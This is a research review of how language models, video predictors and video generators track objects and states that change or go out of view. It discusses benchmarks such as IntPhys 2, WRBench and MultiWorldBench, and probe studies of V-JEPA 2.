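The mistakes are often answers that used to be correct. When Guo and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, a text that kept changing the value of one variable, 331 of its 333 wrong answers were old values of that variable. In dialogues about people's changing preferences, when the model answered with an old value, linear probes could usually still read the current one from its latent state. The model was attending to the old values, and redirecting its attention corrected most of the errors. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models it tested, earlier information interfered with later information more than the reverse. More than 97% of the wrong answers came with no sign of uncertainty.

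A problem like the one with reintroduced objects also appears in longer logs. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, had models read logs in which a service gains, loses and regains permission to use a database. In logs of 64 events, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters refused 11 of the 19 services that had regained permission, and a 7-billion-parameter version refused 15. As with the peach, the models gave more weight to the removal than to the later return. A much larger reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, was right 95% of the time on logs of 256 events and 87% on logs of 1,024, compared with 99% when a separate program kept the current permissions in a table.

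Agents that do office work on a computer have the same difficulty in messier settings. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long computer tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had some of their lowest scores on tasks that required keeping track of several items at once. Systems that store an agent's notes between sessions do not necessarily help. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tested such systems on facts that had changed over several conversations. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing method gave the current fact 20.5% of the time, and a method that recorded which facts had replaced which raised this to 36.3%.

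## What video predictors keep of a hidden object

A video, unlike a text, doesn't name its objects, so a model can represent a ball that has rolled behind a screen only by using earlier frames. Researchers have tested whether video models do this by measuring how badly they predict impossible events and, more recently, by examining what they predict for the hidden region. A model can do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

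### From prediction error to surprise

V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, learns by filling in blanks. Its encoder, f, turns the visible part of a clip into a latent description. Its predictor, p, uses this to predict the description of the parts that the training procedure has blanked out. A second encoder, f̄, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first one's, receives the whole clip x and supplies the correct answers. Training makes this error as small as possible:

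‖p(f(x_visible)) − f̄(x)_masked‖₁

The blanked-out blocks cover the same part of every frame in the clip. The model is therefore trained to fill in regions that are never visible, including things that move into them from outside, but not to predict a region that was visible a moment earlier.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, turned this error into a surprise score without any further training. They moved a short window along each film. The model received the first C frames of the window and predicted the description of the next M frames, and the surprise at time t was the error of that prediction:

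S_t = ‖p(f(V_{t:t+C})) − f̄(V_{t:t+C+M})_{last M frames}‖₁

A film's score is the average of S_t over all its windows. Each matched pair has one possible film and one impossible film. The model is right if the impossible film has the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time.

On IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated films in which objects may vanish, change shape or jump from place to place, V-JEPA was right 98% of the time. Untrained networks were right about half the time. VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels instead of descriptions, and two language models that accept video did about the same as the untrained networks. V-JEPA also did at least as well as people on a version of the test with unpublished answers. Even a model trained on only 128 hours of unique video got more than 70% right on every property.

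Scores were lower on two other sets of videos, at 66% for GRASP and 62% for InfLevel. A smaller V-JEPA did much better than untrained networks on object permanence in both sets, but no better on solidity.

The test settings affect what the 98% shows. V-JEPA generally did best when it predicted 14 frames from a context of only two. At the frame rate used for IntPhys, two frames last about a quarter of a second. A window that starts while the ball is still in view can extend past the moment the screen drops, so the model can predict the ball's return directly from a recent view of it. Garrido and colleagues suspected that this was easier than remembering the ball. They wrote that the model might struggle to predict that a red ball would be visible again if it appeared at the start of a longer context and then went out of sight.

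### Near chance on IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses more realistic films, with moving cameras, detailed backgrounds and longer periods in which the object is out of sight. Each scene has four films. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either changes course or carries straight on. Carrying straight on is impossible with the obstacle and normal without it, so a model cannot succeed just by finding one of the two movements harder to predict. The baseline in infant experiments similarly guards against a preference for one display.

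The table gives the percentage of correct answers on both tests.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos (4 billion parameters) | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | – | 96.4 |

The comparison favors the models, because each score is the best of several runs with different settings. Bordes and colleagues suggest that the drop is partly due to the greater demand on short-term memory. Camera movement cannot be the whole explanation, since the predictive models were also close to chance when the camera was still.

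Newer surprise scores for V-JEPA 2 are no better. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports scores between 52.8% and 54.0% on IntPhys 2, depending on context length. The choice of context also affects results on older tests. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports 50.7% for the original V-JEPA on GRASP with a fixed two-frame context. Garrido and colleagues had found 66% when they chose the best context for each property. The Time-JEPA model, which also learns from physical measurements over time, reached 57.8%.

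Classifiers trained on the models' latent states, known as probes, find more. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes scored roughly 55% to 68% on IntPhys 2, and video generators did about as well as encoders such as V-JEPA 2. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 78.4% for V-JEPA 2 with a probe that can compare different moments of a video, but only 41.2% with a linear probe. All the scores in that paper are multiples of 1/51, which suggests a test of about 51 cases, so a ten-point gap between models may be chance. Such a probe is also trained on labelled examples of impossible events, so some of the accuracy may come from the probe rather than the video model. The general-purpose models in the table date from 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

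### What else raises the error

A model's surprise score, whether high or low, does not prove whether the model has an expectation. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) showed this in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, using a sphere that falls towards either a solid platform or a gap. For each setting, they made one film in which the sphere stops at the height of the platform and one in which it keeps falling. The sphere should stop only when the platform is there, so each setting has one normal film and one impossible film.

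The largest V-JEPA 2 model had a higher average error when the sphere stopped, both at the gap and at the platform. Its error depended on how the sphere moved, not on whether that movement was possible. The gap results alone would suggest that the model expects unsupported objects to fall, while the platform results alone would suggest that it expects solid objects to pass through each other. When Hristov and colleagues used a single threshold to classify films as impossible, they wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible films, including every one in which the sphere came to rest on the platform.

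They also replaced real clips with a single repeated frame. Although nothing happens in these clips, prediction error was higher on average than for the originals. Changing the colours throughout a clip could lower the error. A robot that used prediction error to detect missing objects would therefore raise many false alarms and could miss real losses.

*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that most tests add up the error over large parts of the picture or long stretches of time, so a high score could come from something elsewhere in the scene. Xie and Alanwar had a similar difficulty with films of magic tricks, including some in which an object disappears from a closed hand. V-JEPA 2's error followed the amount of movement on the screen and, beyond that, had no connection with the moments that people had rated as surprising. The model may have had no expectation about the object,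 or the error may have been a poor way to detect one.

### Two worlds that differ only where the model cannot see

To separate these possibilities, Xie and Alanwar built what they call a belief probe. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, its main form needs no trained classifier. It works as follows:

- The researchers make two films of a ball moving in a straight line across a textured background. The films are identical up to a certain frame. After that, the ball carries on in one (the "present" world) and has vanished in the other (the "absent" world). The two differ only in a strip along the ball's path.
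- They remove this strip from the encoder's input from that frame on. What remains is the same for both films.
- The predictor fills in a description of the missing strip, ẑ.
- The encoder receives each complete film and supplies the two descriptions that would have been correct, z_present and z_absent. The researchers check which of them ẑ is closer to around the ball's expected position, separately for each step of two frames, or 0.27 seconds.

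In this version, the researchers hide the ball by withholding part of the input rather than by covering it with something in the picture. In a second version, a visible box closes over the ball, either stays put or moves away with it, and later opens. The model has to predict what is inside.

The main result is the share of 60 scenes in which the prediction is closer to the present world. A value of 0.92 means 55 scenes out of 60, and does not mean that the model is 92% confident. Because a bare majority of small differences could produce the same decision as large ones, Xie and Alanwar also report a signed distance:

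e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

This is 1 if the prediction matches the present world exactly, −1 if it matches the absent world exactly, and 0 if it is equally far from both.

The controls show what a model with no memory of the ball would score. In one, the ball is never drawn, so any "present" answer reflects a bias in the test. In another, the ball leaves the picture just as the strip disappears or the box closes, so the ball was in the scene but is not in the hidden area. The researchers also scored a simple copying rule that fills the strip with the encoder's description of the last view.

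### A quarter of a second

V-JEPA 2 comes in three sizes, called ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g from smallest to largest. The table gives the results for ViT-H by the number of seconds since the ball was last visible.

| Scene | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Moving ball, never drawn | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
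| Moving ball, copying rule | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Stationary ball, never drawn | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Stationary ball, copying rule | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Ball in a moving box | – | – | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Ball in a still box | – | – | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

When the ball is moving, it goes from present to absent in the prediction in a single step. The larger and smaller models behave much the same way. When the ball is stationary, ViT-H predicts it in 41% of scenes on average from half a second on, and the other two sizes predict it in 13% and 16%. The copying rule does far better here, so the model's prediction retains less of the ball than the last view the model was given. For a ball in a box, the prediction is almost always an empty box.

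In a second experiment, the researchers made the strip visible again for the last four frames, with the ball in it. A person who saw the ball before and after the gap would conclude that it had been there throughout, but the model's prediction changed only in the step next to the ball's return, from 0.00 to 0.15.

### What the encoder has and the predictor leaves out

The encoder's output still contains information about the hidden ball. When the encoder receives the complete video, a linear classifier can tell from its output whether the ball is there with perfect accuracy, even if the ball is only four pixels in radius. After a box closes over the ball and moves away, the part of the encoder's output that describes the box still indicates what is inside, with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00 for three and a half seconds. But when Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's classifier to the predictor's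 output, it found the ball in the box in only 2% of scenes after half a second and in none later.

This shows that the predictor had the information it needed, but it is not quite evidence of memory in the encoder. The encoder processes all the frames of a clip at once, so its description of a closed box can draw directly on the frames in which the box was open. Information that never gets past the encoder would not affect the plan of a robot that uses such a predictor, because the plan depends on the predicted scene.

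The prediction keeps some trace of the ball. In the moving-ball test, e falls from +0.014 to −0.030 in the first step, a small change that is enough to reverse almost every decision. When the ball was never drawn, e is −0.094, so the prediction still differs measurably from that of a model with nothing to remember. Xie and Alanwar estimated the size of the trace by the prediction's position on a line from the world without the ball (0) to the world with it (1). After half a second, a moving ball was at 0.43, compared with 0.14 for a ball that was never drawn and 0.87 for the copying rule. After subtracting the 0.14 baseline, the prediction kept about 40% of what copying would have kept. Across model sizes and conditions, this share ranged from 14% to 60%.

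Whether this counts as object permanence depends on what the representation is for. An infant's weak representation of a hidden object may guide its gaze but not its reach. Similarly, a trace that never leads the model to predict that the object is present may be of little use to a planner, though a designer could try to read it out separately.

ViT-H kept track of the hidden ball for longer when the test was closer to V-JEPA 2's training. V-JEPA 2 learned with about 90% of each frame blanked out, whereas the main test leaves most of the picture visible. Xie and Alanwar therefore tried a version in which they blanked out a block in every frame, along with a random 90% of the rest of the picture, and let the ball approach the block in view for about two seconds. ViT-H then kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds after it entered the block, with values between 0.87 and 1.00, while ViT-L and ViT-g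 still lost it within 0.3 seconds. One explanation is that a predictor fills a gap from the surrounding picture at the same instant when much of it is visible, and ViT-H uses earlier frames only when those surroundings are missing. Xie and Alanwar regard this as a hypothesis, since their other experiments do not clearly support it.

### Pixels and next pieces

Xie and Alanwar adapted the probe for two other kinds of video model. VideoMAE, which reconstructs missing pixels, kept almost nothing of the hidden ball. Its larger version filled in the biggest ball for about 0.3 seconds and barely filled in the smaller ones.

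Cosmos, a model from Nvidia, compresses a video into a series of discrete pieces and predicts each from the ones before. The researchers measured, in nats (a unit of log-probability), how much more probable the model made an opened box with a ball in it than one without. They then subtracted the same measurement for a control scene. A positive result means that the model kept information about the ball.

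When the box stayed put, the result was +20.7 nats after about one second and +18.7 after about two. When the box carried the ball away, the result was −2.7 nats after about one second and −10.3 after about two. The −2.7 could easily be zero, and the researchers have no explanation for the −10.3.

These figures use the control in which the ball leaves the picture as the box closes. Compared only with a box that had never held a ball, the moving box scored +20.1 after one second. That score is not clear evidence of memory, because Cosmos gave a ball at least as much probability when the ball had left the picture as when it had entered the box. It apparently expected a ball somewhere in the scene, without connecting it to the box. A model watching a parent carry the tablets away in a closed bag would likewise have to connect the tablets to the bag.

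### Three thousand steps on boxes

Predicting descriptions instead of pixels does not necessarily make a model lose a hidden object. Xie and Alanwar trained the smallest V-JEPA 2 further on ordinary video, with the usual kind of mask, and it then kept track of a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. When some of the training masks hid a region only from partway through the clip, the model tended to predict that the object had stopped where it was last seen.

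The model needed separate training to handle containers. The researchers left the ViT-H encoder unchanged and trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on artificial scenes in which a ball may enter a box that later opens. For most of the training, the predictor had to predict the inside of the opened box. The training took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Afterwards, the model predicted the ball in the box in every test scene where it had entered, for moving and still boxes and for up to 2.93 seconds. It almost never did so when the ball had missed the box or never existed.

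A perfect score is less impressive here because the same program drew the training and test scenes. With backgrounds taken from real video, the model still scored between 0.85 and 0.97. In the test where the strip becomes visible again at the end, the training also led the model to keep predicting a ball for up to 1.6 seconds of the gap, even when the strip turned out to be empty.

The training also raised ViT-H's score on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%, but the control experiments contradict the inference that IntPhys measures object permanence. One control used the same kind of scenes but no longer singled out the inside of the opened box as the part to predict. Another froze everything in place. A third moved every object to a random position in every frame, so only the background could persist between frames. The table gives IntPhys scores under two ways of computing surprise: using a fixed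 context of two frames, and taking the lowest surprise over several context lengths. The last two columns give results from the belief probe.

| Extra training of ViT-H | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, lowest surprise | Moving ball after 1.07 s | Ball in a closed box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 70.0% | 0.03 | at most 0.17 |
| Inside of boxes | 93.3% | 91.4% | – | 1.00 |
| No focus on boxes | 94.3% | 93.3% | 0.88 | at most 0.30 |
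| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 0.18 | at most 0.30 |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 91.0% | 0.58 | at most 0.30 |

Models that could not keep a ball in a box gained as much on IntPhys as the one that could, so for these models, at least, a higher IntPhys score is not evidence of a better record of hidden objects. Under the two-frame rule, even training on scenes in which objects jump about raised the score by 4.5 points, nearly half of the largest gain. That part of the gain probably comes from exposure to simple computer-generated pictures, and the rest seems to come from learning that things persist in place. But under the other rule, training on motionless scenes gives no advantage over training on jumping objects. This disagreement may partly reflect Xie and Alanwar's implementation, since they could not reproduce Garrido and colleagues' published scores with that rule.

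### The hand that held a coin

Xie and Alanwar also used video of a real hand closing and opening again, with a coin drawn on the open palm before it closed. Unlike with the boxes, the encoder itself lost most of the information about the coin. A classifier could tell whether a coin was present with 0.75 to 0.89 accuracy while the palm was open, but only 0.56 to 0.59 once the hand had closed, which is little better than guessing.

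The researchers first trained a predictor on two situations, one in which the coin was in the hand when it closed and one in which there had never been a coin. The predictor learned to distinguish these. They then tested it on a third situation, in which the coin had been on the palm but was gone 0.8 seconds before the hand closed. The predictor predicted that the hand would reveal a coin in all of these cases, more often than when the coin really was inside (1.00 compared with 0.75). It had learned that a hand that once held a coin will show one again, which was always true in its training examples.

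A robot's predictor with this shortcut would predict that the tablets were in the drawer even if the parent had taken them out just before shutting it. Language models that give too much weight to a removal make the opposite error. Both systems react to something that happened to the object without working out where the whole sequence of events leaves it.

Training the encoder as well, on all three situations and on boxes, removed the shortcut. The system then separated the three cases perfectly on eight new clips and nearly as well on four clips of two new people, although the coin had gone in only three of the eight clips and two of the four. On a set of filmed magic tricks, it predicted a coin in 56% of cases when there was one and in about 40% when it had been taken away. The training also lowered the IntPhys score to about 30%, well below chance.

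All the curves for hidden balls come from one drawing program, with a single path, a single speed and 60 scenes per point. The researchers have not yet run the two-world test on real video of objects going out of sight. They also did not include a model with built-in memory, which would have shown how high a good tracker scores on the probe. The sudden loss is well established for these models in these scenes, but less certain for real settings such as a kitchen. The probe also tests only whether a ball is there, so a model could pass it without being able to distinguish one ball from another.

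### Where the encoder represents physics

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained probes at every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 encoders to tell possible from impossible IntPhys videos. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy was near chance in the early layers, rose to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through, peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAEv2 model showed a similar rise, although VideoMAEv2 models do poorly when tested on their own prediction error. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) found less difference between layers, with accuracy of about 70% at both the first layer and the best one.

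The information that separated possible from impossible films was spread across many directions in latent space. Joseph and colleagues repeatedly found the direction that best separated the two, removed it and trained a new probe on what was left. The probes failed after about 20 rounds. Probes for a ball's direction of motion took 40 to 50 rounds to fail, and a probe could read that motion from many parts of the picture, including parts that did not contain the ball. The researchers conclude that these encoders have nothing like the compact list of objects, positions and speeds that a video game keeps.

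That makes it harder to edit one fact about one object. Changing the latent state along a single direction left the decoded direction of motion more than 80 degrees from the target, while changing it along all the directions together brought it within half a degree. The test measured whether a probe read the new value, which does not show that a predictor would have moved the ball accordingly. The work also covers only encoders trained to predict missing parts of their input. Telling possible videos from impossible ones is a much coarser ability than keeping a record of a particular ball.

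### Whether more video would help

Infants learn what to expect of hidden objects from far less visual input than V-JEPA 2 received, so the kind of experience might matter more than the amount. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a V-JEPA model trained on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 52% for V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than a million hours, and 54% for a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of instructional videos. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, and that models may also need data about an agent's own movements and actions. Unlike a passive viewer, a child who lifts a cloth can learn what its own action uncovers.

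The evidence for this is weak. When every model scores close to chance, comparing them gives little evidence about which kind of training is better, and a trained probe can find information that surprise scores miss. The children's recordings also cover only a small part of what the children saw. Xie and Alanwar's experiments are evidence against it, since a predictor learned from pictures alone to keep track of a ball in a box once the training required it to predict what was inside. But that training taught one rule about boxes, while a child learns about bags, drawers, pockets and hands without separate training on each.

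Action data might still help with the general case. Hristov and colleagues found that giving the wrong action to three models that take actions as input raised their prediction error, so these models do use the actions. The natural next test is to run the belief probe on the robot version of V-JEPA 2, which Xie and Alanwar did not do.

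## Whether objects in generated video and playable worlds persist out of view

A video generator has to draw the whole scene, so when the camera turns away from an object and then back, viewers can see whether the object is still there without using a probe or a surprise score. But the generator can also get the camera movement or the event itself wrong, and a video with either fault reveals little about what the model retained about the object.

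### What should be there when the camera returns

An object that goes off screen can come back exactly as it was, come back changed as off-screen events should have changed it, or be lost. Lost objects include those that reappear in the wrong place or as two objects.

Coming back unchanged is right in some cases and wrong in others. A bottle on a table that nobody touches should look the same after the camera has turned away and back. The bowl of melting ice should not, and neither should a cat that was about to jump. Let x be the state of the scene when the camera turns away, let F be the rule by which the scene changes in one step, and suppose the camera is away for n steps. The correct state on return is:

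x_return = Fⁿ(x)

A model that stores the last view and restores it returns x, which is correct only when Fⁿ(x) = x. This holds for the untouched bottle, and by coincidence for a pendulum that has swung through a whole number of periods. A test that uses only still scenes therefore cannot distinguish a model that simulates what happens out of view from one that restores the last view. For the robot in the kitchen, a stored picture of the shut drawer is good enough unless the camera turns away just as the child reaches for the handle, because the drawer may then open out of view.

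### A cat that should be on the bed

*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WRBench, a test built around events that are still going on when the camera leaves. In one case, the opening picture shows a cat on a bedroom floor, and the prompt has the cat jump onto the bed. When the camera returns, the cat should be on the bed, but in generated videos it may still be on the floor, have vanished, or have split into two cats. Some models keep the cat in view the whole time by moving it with the camera.

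WRBench has 25 families of scenes. In each family, the object may move to a new place, change where it is (by folding or tipping over, for example), do both or do neither. Lu and colleagues collected 9,600 videos from 23 models and measured six things separately:

- how closely the camera followed the requested path, for models that accept a path
- whether the camera turned in the requested direction, for models that accept only words
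- whether the images held together, without cuts or collapsing shapes
- whether the object's place and state were right while it was in view
- whether the object left the picture and came back clearly enough to judge
- whether its place and state were right on return

Only 2,073 of the videos passed the fifth step. The table gives results for eight of the models. The scores for state run from 0 to 1.

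| Model | What guides the new view | Videos with a judgeable return | State, in view | State, on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen3C | 3D record of the scene | 73.0% | 0.558 | 0.640 |
| InSpatio World | existing video | 62.3% | 0.668 | 0.664 |
| HyDRA | existing video | 33.2% | 0.500 | 0.445 |
| HunyuanWorldPlay | camera or action controls | 20.8% | 0.523 | 0.603 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1 (14 billion parameters) | camera or action controls | 18.2% | 0.530 | 0.621 |
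| Wan-Fun 2.1 (1.3 billion) | camera or action controls | 13.8% | 0.513 | 0.657 |
| LingBot-World, action version | camera or action controls | 6.4% | 0.719 | 0.725 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | text only | 6.3% | 0.759 | 0.642 |

Good video quality and camera control are evidently not enough to make objects persist out of view. Hailuo 2.3 makes some of the best videos by the usual standards, but it nearly always keeps the object on screen, so its videos rarely test persistence. HyDRA followed the requested camera path more closely than any other model but had the lowest score for the object's state when it came back into view.

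A language model with 9 billion parameters answers yes-or-no questions about each video, and the score is the average probability it gives to the answers that count in the video's favour. A score of 0.62 therefore doesn't mean that 62% of the objects came back in the right state. To check the scores, Lu and colleagues collected 2,547 human verdicts, most of them comparisons between two videos. For state on return, the automatic comparison favoured the video people didn't choose in 8 of 136 pairs. This is good support for using the scores to rank videos, but weaker support for interpreting their absolute values.

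The larger models did not do better. The score for state on return was 0.66 for the small Wan-Fun 2.1 model and 0.62 for the one with about ten times as many parameters. A second pair of Wan models showed a smaller drop, from 0.664 to 0.649. The Wan-Fun 2.1 averages probably cover only about 70 videos for the small model and 90 for the large one, and the scenes differ because the large model brought the object back more often. These results are therefore weaker evidence that size hurts than that it fails to help.

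Changes in place were harder for the models than changes of location. Across the models, moving the object raised the score for state on return by 0.038, and changing it in place lowered the score by 0.068. Lu and colleagues suggest that a move gives the model a new position to track against a fixed room, while folding a cloth or tipping a cup does not. But changes in place also lowered the score for the object's position while it was still in view. That drop was 0.114, larger than the drop in either score on return. Models have trouble drawing these changes even on camera, so some of the errors on return may have started before the object left view.

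Lu and colleagues conclude that when an object comes back into view, current systems show it in the state it was in when it left. This fits Gen3C, which re-projects a stored 3D record of the scene and so has no information about changes missing from that record. It scored 0.711 on return when the object had moved and 0.559 when it had changed in place, the largest such gap among the models compared. For the other models, the conclusion rests more on individual videos than on the averages, which don't distinguish an object that came back unchanged from one that came back wrong in another way. Most of the models in the table scored higher on return than in view, but the two columns cover different videos, so the averages alone can't show how much looking away hurts performance.

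### When the camera hardly moves

*Memobench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares generated videos with real outcomes, using 360 reference clips in which a process continues while the camera is turned away. Of these clips, 196 were made in a game engine, and the other 164 were filmed indoors and show processes such as pouring powder. Ten models received the first frame and a description, and seven of them also received a camera path or a series of actions.

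To measure whether the object reappears, a detector looks for something that matches the object's description in each frame after the camera's return. If p_i is the detector's confidence in frame i, or 0 when it finds nothing, and there are n such frames, the score is:

S = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n) / n

HunyuanWorldPlay scored highest at 0.582, followed by LingBot-World at 0.381 and LTX-Video at 0.330. LTX-Video's camera barely moved, however, so in many of its videos the object never left the picture. LTX-Video also scored highest on memory questions that a language model answered from the videos (57.0 out of 100, against 55.6 for HunyuanWorldPlay). A model can therefore appear to remember an object just by keeping it in view.

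The reappearance score is lenient because it accepts any object that fits the description, so a fresh bowl of ice passes as easily as the half-melted one that should be there. But it can also be strict, since detecting the object in every frame with a confidence of 0.58 gives the same score as detecting it with certainty in 58% of frames and not at all in the rest. The low scores are still evidence that models often lose objects, because HunyuanWorldPlay follows the camera path fairly well and most of the other models score far below it. The scores don't measure how often a returning object is in the right state.

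### Worlds with a player in them

In a playable world, the player decides when to look away and for how long, and the model can't predict which objects will matter later. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists persistent state in learned worlds among the less established parts of the field.

The playable models that Chen and colleagues tested had very different reappearance scores. HunyuanWorldPlay had the best score of all ten models tested, Matrix-Game 2.0 had the worst at 0.157, and Hunyuan-GameCraft scored 0.266. Matrix-Game 2.0 often failed to follow the camera path and drifted into a different scene, so its score is low partly because it didn't turn back to the right place. Neither this test nor WRBench includes any of Google DeepMind's Genie models, so their results may not apply to Genie.

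A second player allows a stricter test, because one player can change something and the other can go and check whether the change is still there. *WorldFoundry* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar requirement in its definition of a generative world model. An action must leave a trace in the model's state that constrains later predictions, and a plausible picture is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of such a trace.

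*MultiWorldBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-player idea to generated versions of the block-building game Minecraft. It tested two models built for two players, Solaris and Gamma-World, along with a single-player version of Solaris, and scored recordings of the real game the same way. Scores are out of 100. The first row gives partial credit, and in the other rows each case either passes or fails.

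| What both players should find | Cases | Real game | Solaris | Gamma-World | Solaris, single-player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new or destroyed block looks the same in both views | 120 | 86.7 | 32.5 | 36.7 | 8.3 |
| The change is still there when the other player comes back | 50 | 86.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Two blocks placed on one spot at the same moment give one shared result | 30 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
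| Removing an obstacle reveals the building the other player already sees | 75 | 89.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| A building is the same after 3.5 seconds out of both views | 20 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The real game does not forget blocks, so the shortfall in its score of 86 in the second row comes from mistakes by the automatic judge or recordings in which the spot was hard to see. The three learned models passed 4, 3 and 1 of the 50 cases in that row, and these differences are too small to mean much.

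These failures also have causes other than forgetting. The models often moved a player too far or failed to place a block when ordered to, which left no block whose persistence could be tested. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can keep a case from testing what it was designed to test. Gamma-World's drop from 36.7 in the first row to 8.0 in the second suggests that memory is also part of the problem, although the second row has a stricter scoring rule.

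A building passes in the last row if its layout, roof and openings stay similar enough for a judge to accept it as the same one. None of the three models met this standard. Even a high score would not have proved that a model tracks numerical identity, because an exact duplicate in the same place would also pass.

### Infant experiments as drawing tasks

Zhang, Yu and colleagues turned infant experiments into tasks for video generators, which they describe in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026). Instead of watching an impossible event, as Baillargeon's infants did, the model receives the first half of a five-second film and has to produce a possible second half. The test, called WROP, uses 150 programs that each generate thousands of versions of one scene. Ninety of them concern object permanence and 60 concern solidity, in six families:

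- an object passes behind a screen and should come out on the other side
- a screen moves across a row of still objects and should reveal them unchanged
- an object goes into a container, which may then move
- an object meets a barrier with a hole that is either too small for it or large enough
- something removes an object's support
- a moving object hits others

Twenty people compared continuations from 14 models, two at a time, without knowing which model had made which. They chose the better one on three criteria together: match with the text, natural motion and the persistence of objects. Zhang and colleagues turned 361 such comparisons into ratings on the scale that chess players use. On that scale, the chance that people prefer model A to model B depends on the difference between their ratings:

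P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two commercial models, Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, tied for first with a rating of 1724. A 16-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on 1.5 million films from their own programs came third with 1680. Grok Imagine was the best of the other models that continue a film from its last frame, with 1457. By the rating formula, people should prefer the fine-tuned model to Grok Imagine about 78% of the time.

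Preference ratings measure which videos people like more, not how often the models get the outcome right. If all 14 models lost the ball behind the screen, people would still prefer some videos to others, and one model would still rank first. People can also prefer a video with smoother motion to one that keeps better track of its objects. The ratings partly reflect format as well. Seven of the models repaint the input video frame by frame, so their output covers the same period as the input and cannot show what happens next.

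The fine-tuned model's third place is impressive given that its videos measure only 320 by 192 pixels. But Zhang and colleagues did not have people rate the model before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning's contribution to this result is unknown. The 300 test videos also came from the same 150 programs as the training videos. Success on them shows that the model learned to handle new versions of scenes it was trained on, which is a weaker achievement than tracking objects in an unfamiliar kind of scene. Within the scene families, the model ranked first when a screen moved across still objects, third with containers and eighth with collisions, though each of these rankings rests on fewer than 100 comparisons.

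One of the container scenes resembles the three-cup example. Three identical cups stand on a turntable with a ball under the front one, and the table makes half a turn. The fine-tuned model lifted the cup now at the back and showed the ball under it. Seedance 2.5, which came fourth overall, turned the table correctly but then lifted the cup at the front and showed the ball there, as if the ball had stayed in place while its cup moved. Because the film ends by showing where the ball is, training on such films can reward a model for tracking the right cup. Zhang and colleagues chose this single film to illustrate a difference, so it is weak evidence of how often either model gets the scene right.

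### When the server throws the state away

Some losses may come from how the model is served rather than from the model itself. Lin raises this objection against WRBench, among other targets, in *Persistent Computational State* (2026). Companies run world models on servers that handle many requests and usually free each request's memory when it ends. This is harmless for a language model, because the server still has the text and can recompute everything else from it. But a world model's state can include things that no server could recompute later, such as its position in a sequence of random numbers.

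Lin tested the idea on three models with different kinds of memory: Cosmos3-Nano, WorldMem and Matrix-Game 2.0. For each model, Lin saved the state, let the model carry on elsewhere, then restored the state and continued. The result was identical to the last digit to that of a run that had never left. The saved state was small for two of the models, including Cosmos3-Nano, which needed only its latest picture and the state of its random number generator, about 1.4 megabytes. Matrix-Game 2.0 needed about 1.7 gigabytes. When Lin restored everything except the correct random state, the continuations changed, so the models were using the saved state.

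Like loading a saved game, this restores the world as it was at the moment of saving, and Lin says that it does not simulate hidden events. In the bedroom scene, the cat would still be on the floor. Anything a player did after the save would be lost. The objection also does not fit much of the evidence above well, because in most of these tests the camera leaves and returns within a single generated clip, with no break at which a server would discard anything.

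One of Lin's own comparisons also counts against the objection. When many users shared one processor, WorldMem scored 0.58 for consistency on return with its full state saved and 0.60 with only the latest picture saved, so discarding the rest did not make the returning scene less consistent by that measure. Saved states are still valuable when a system needs to return to exactly the same point, for instance when a robot's planner compares several actions from one starting position.

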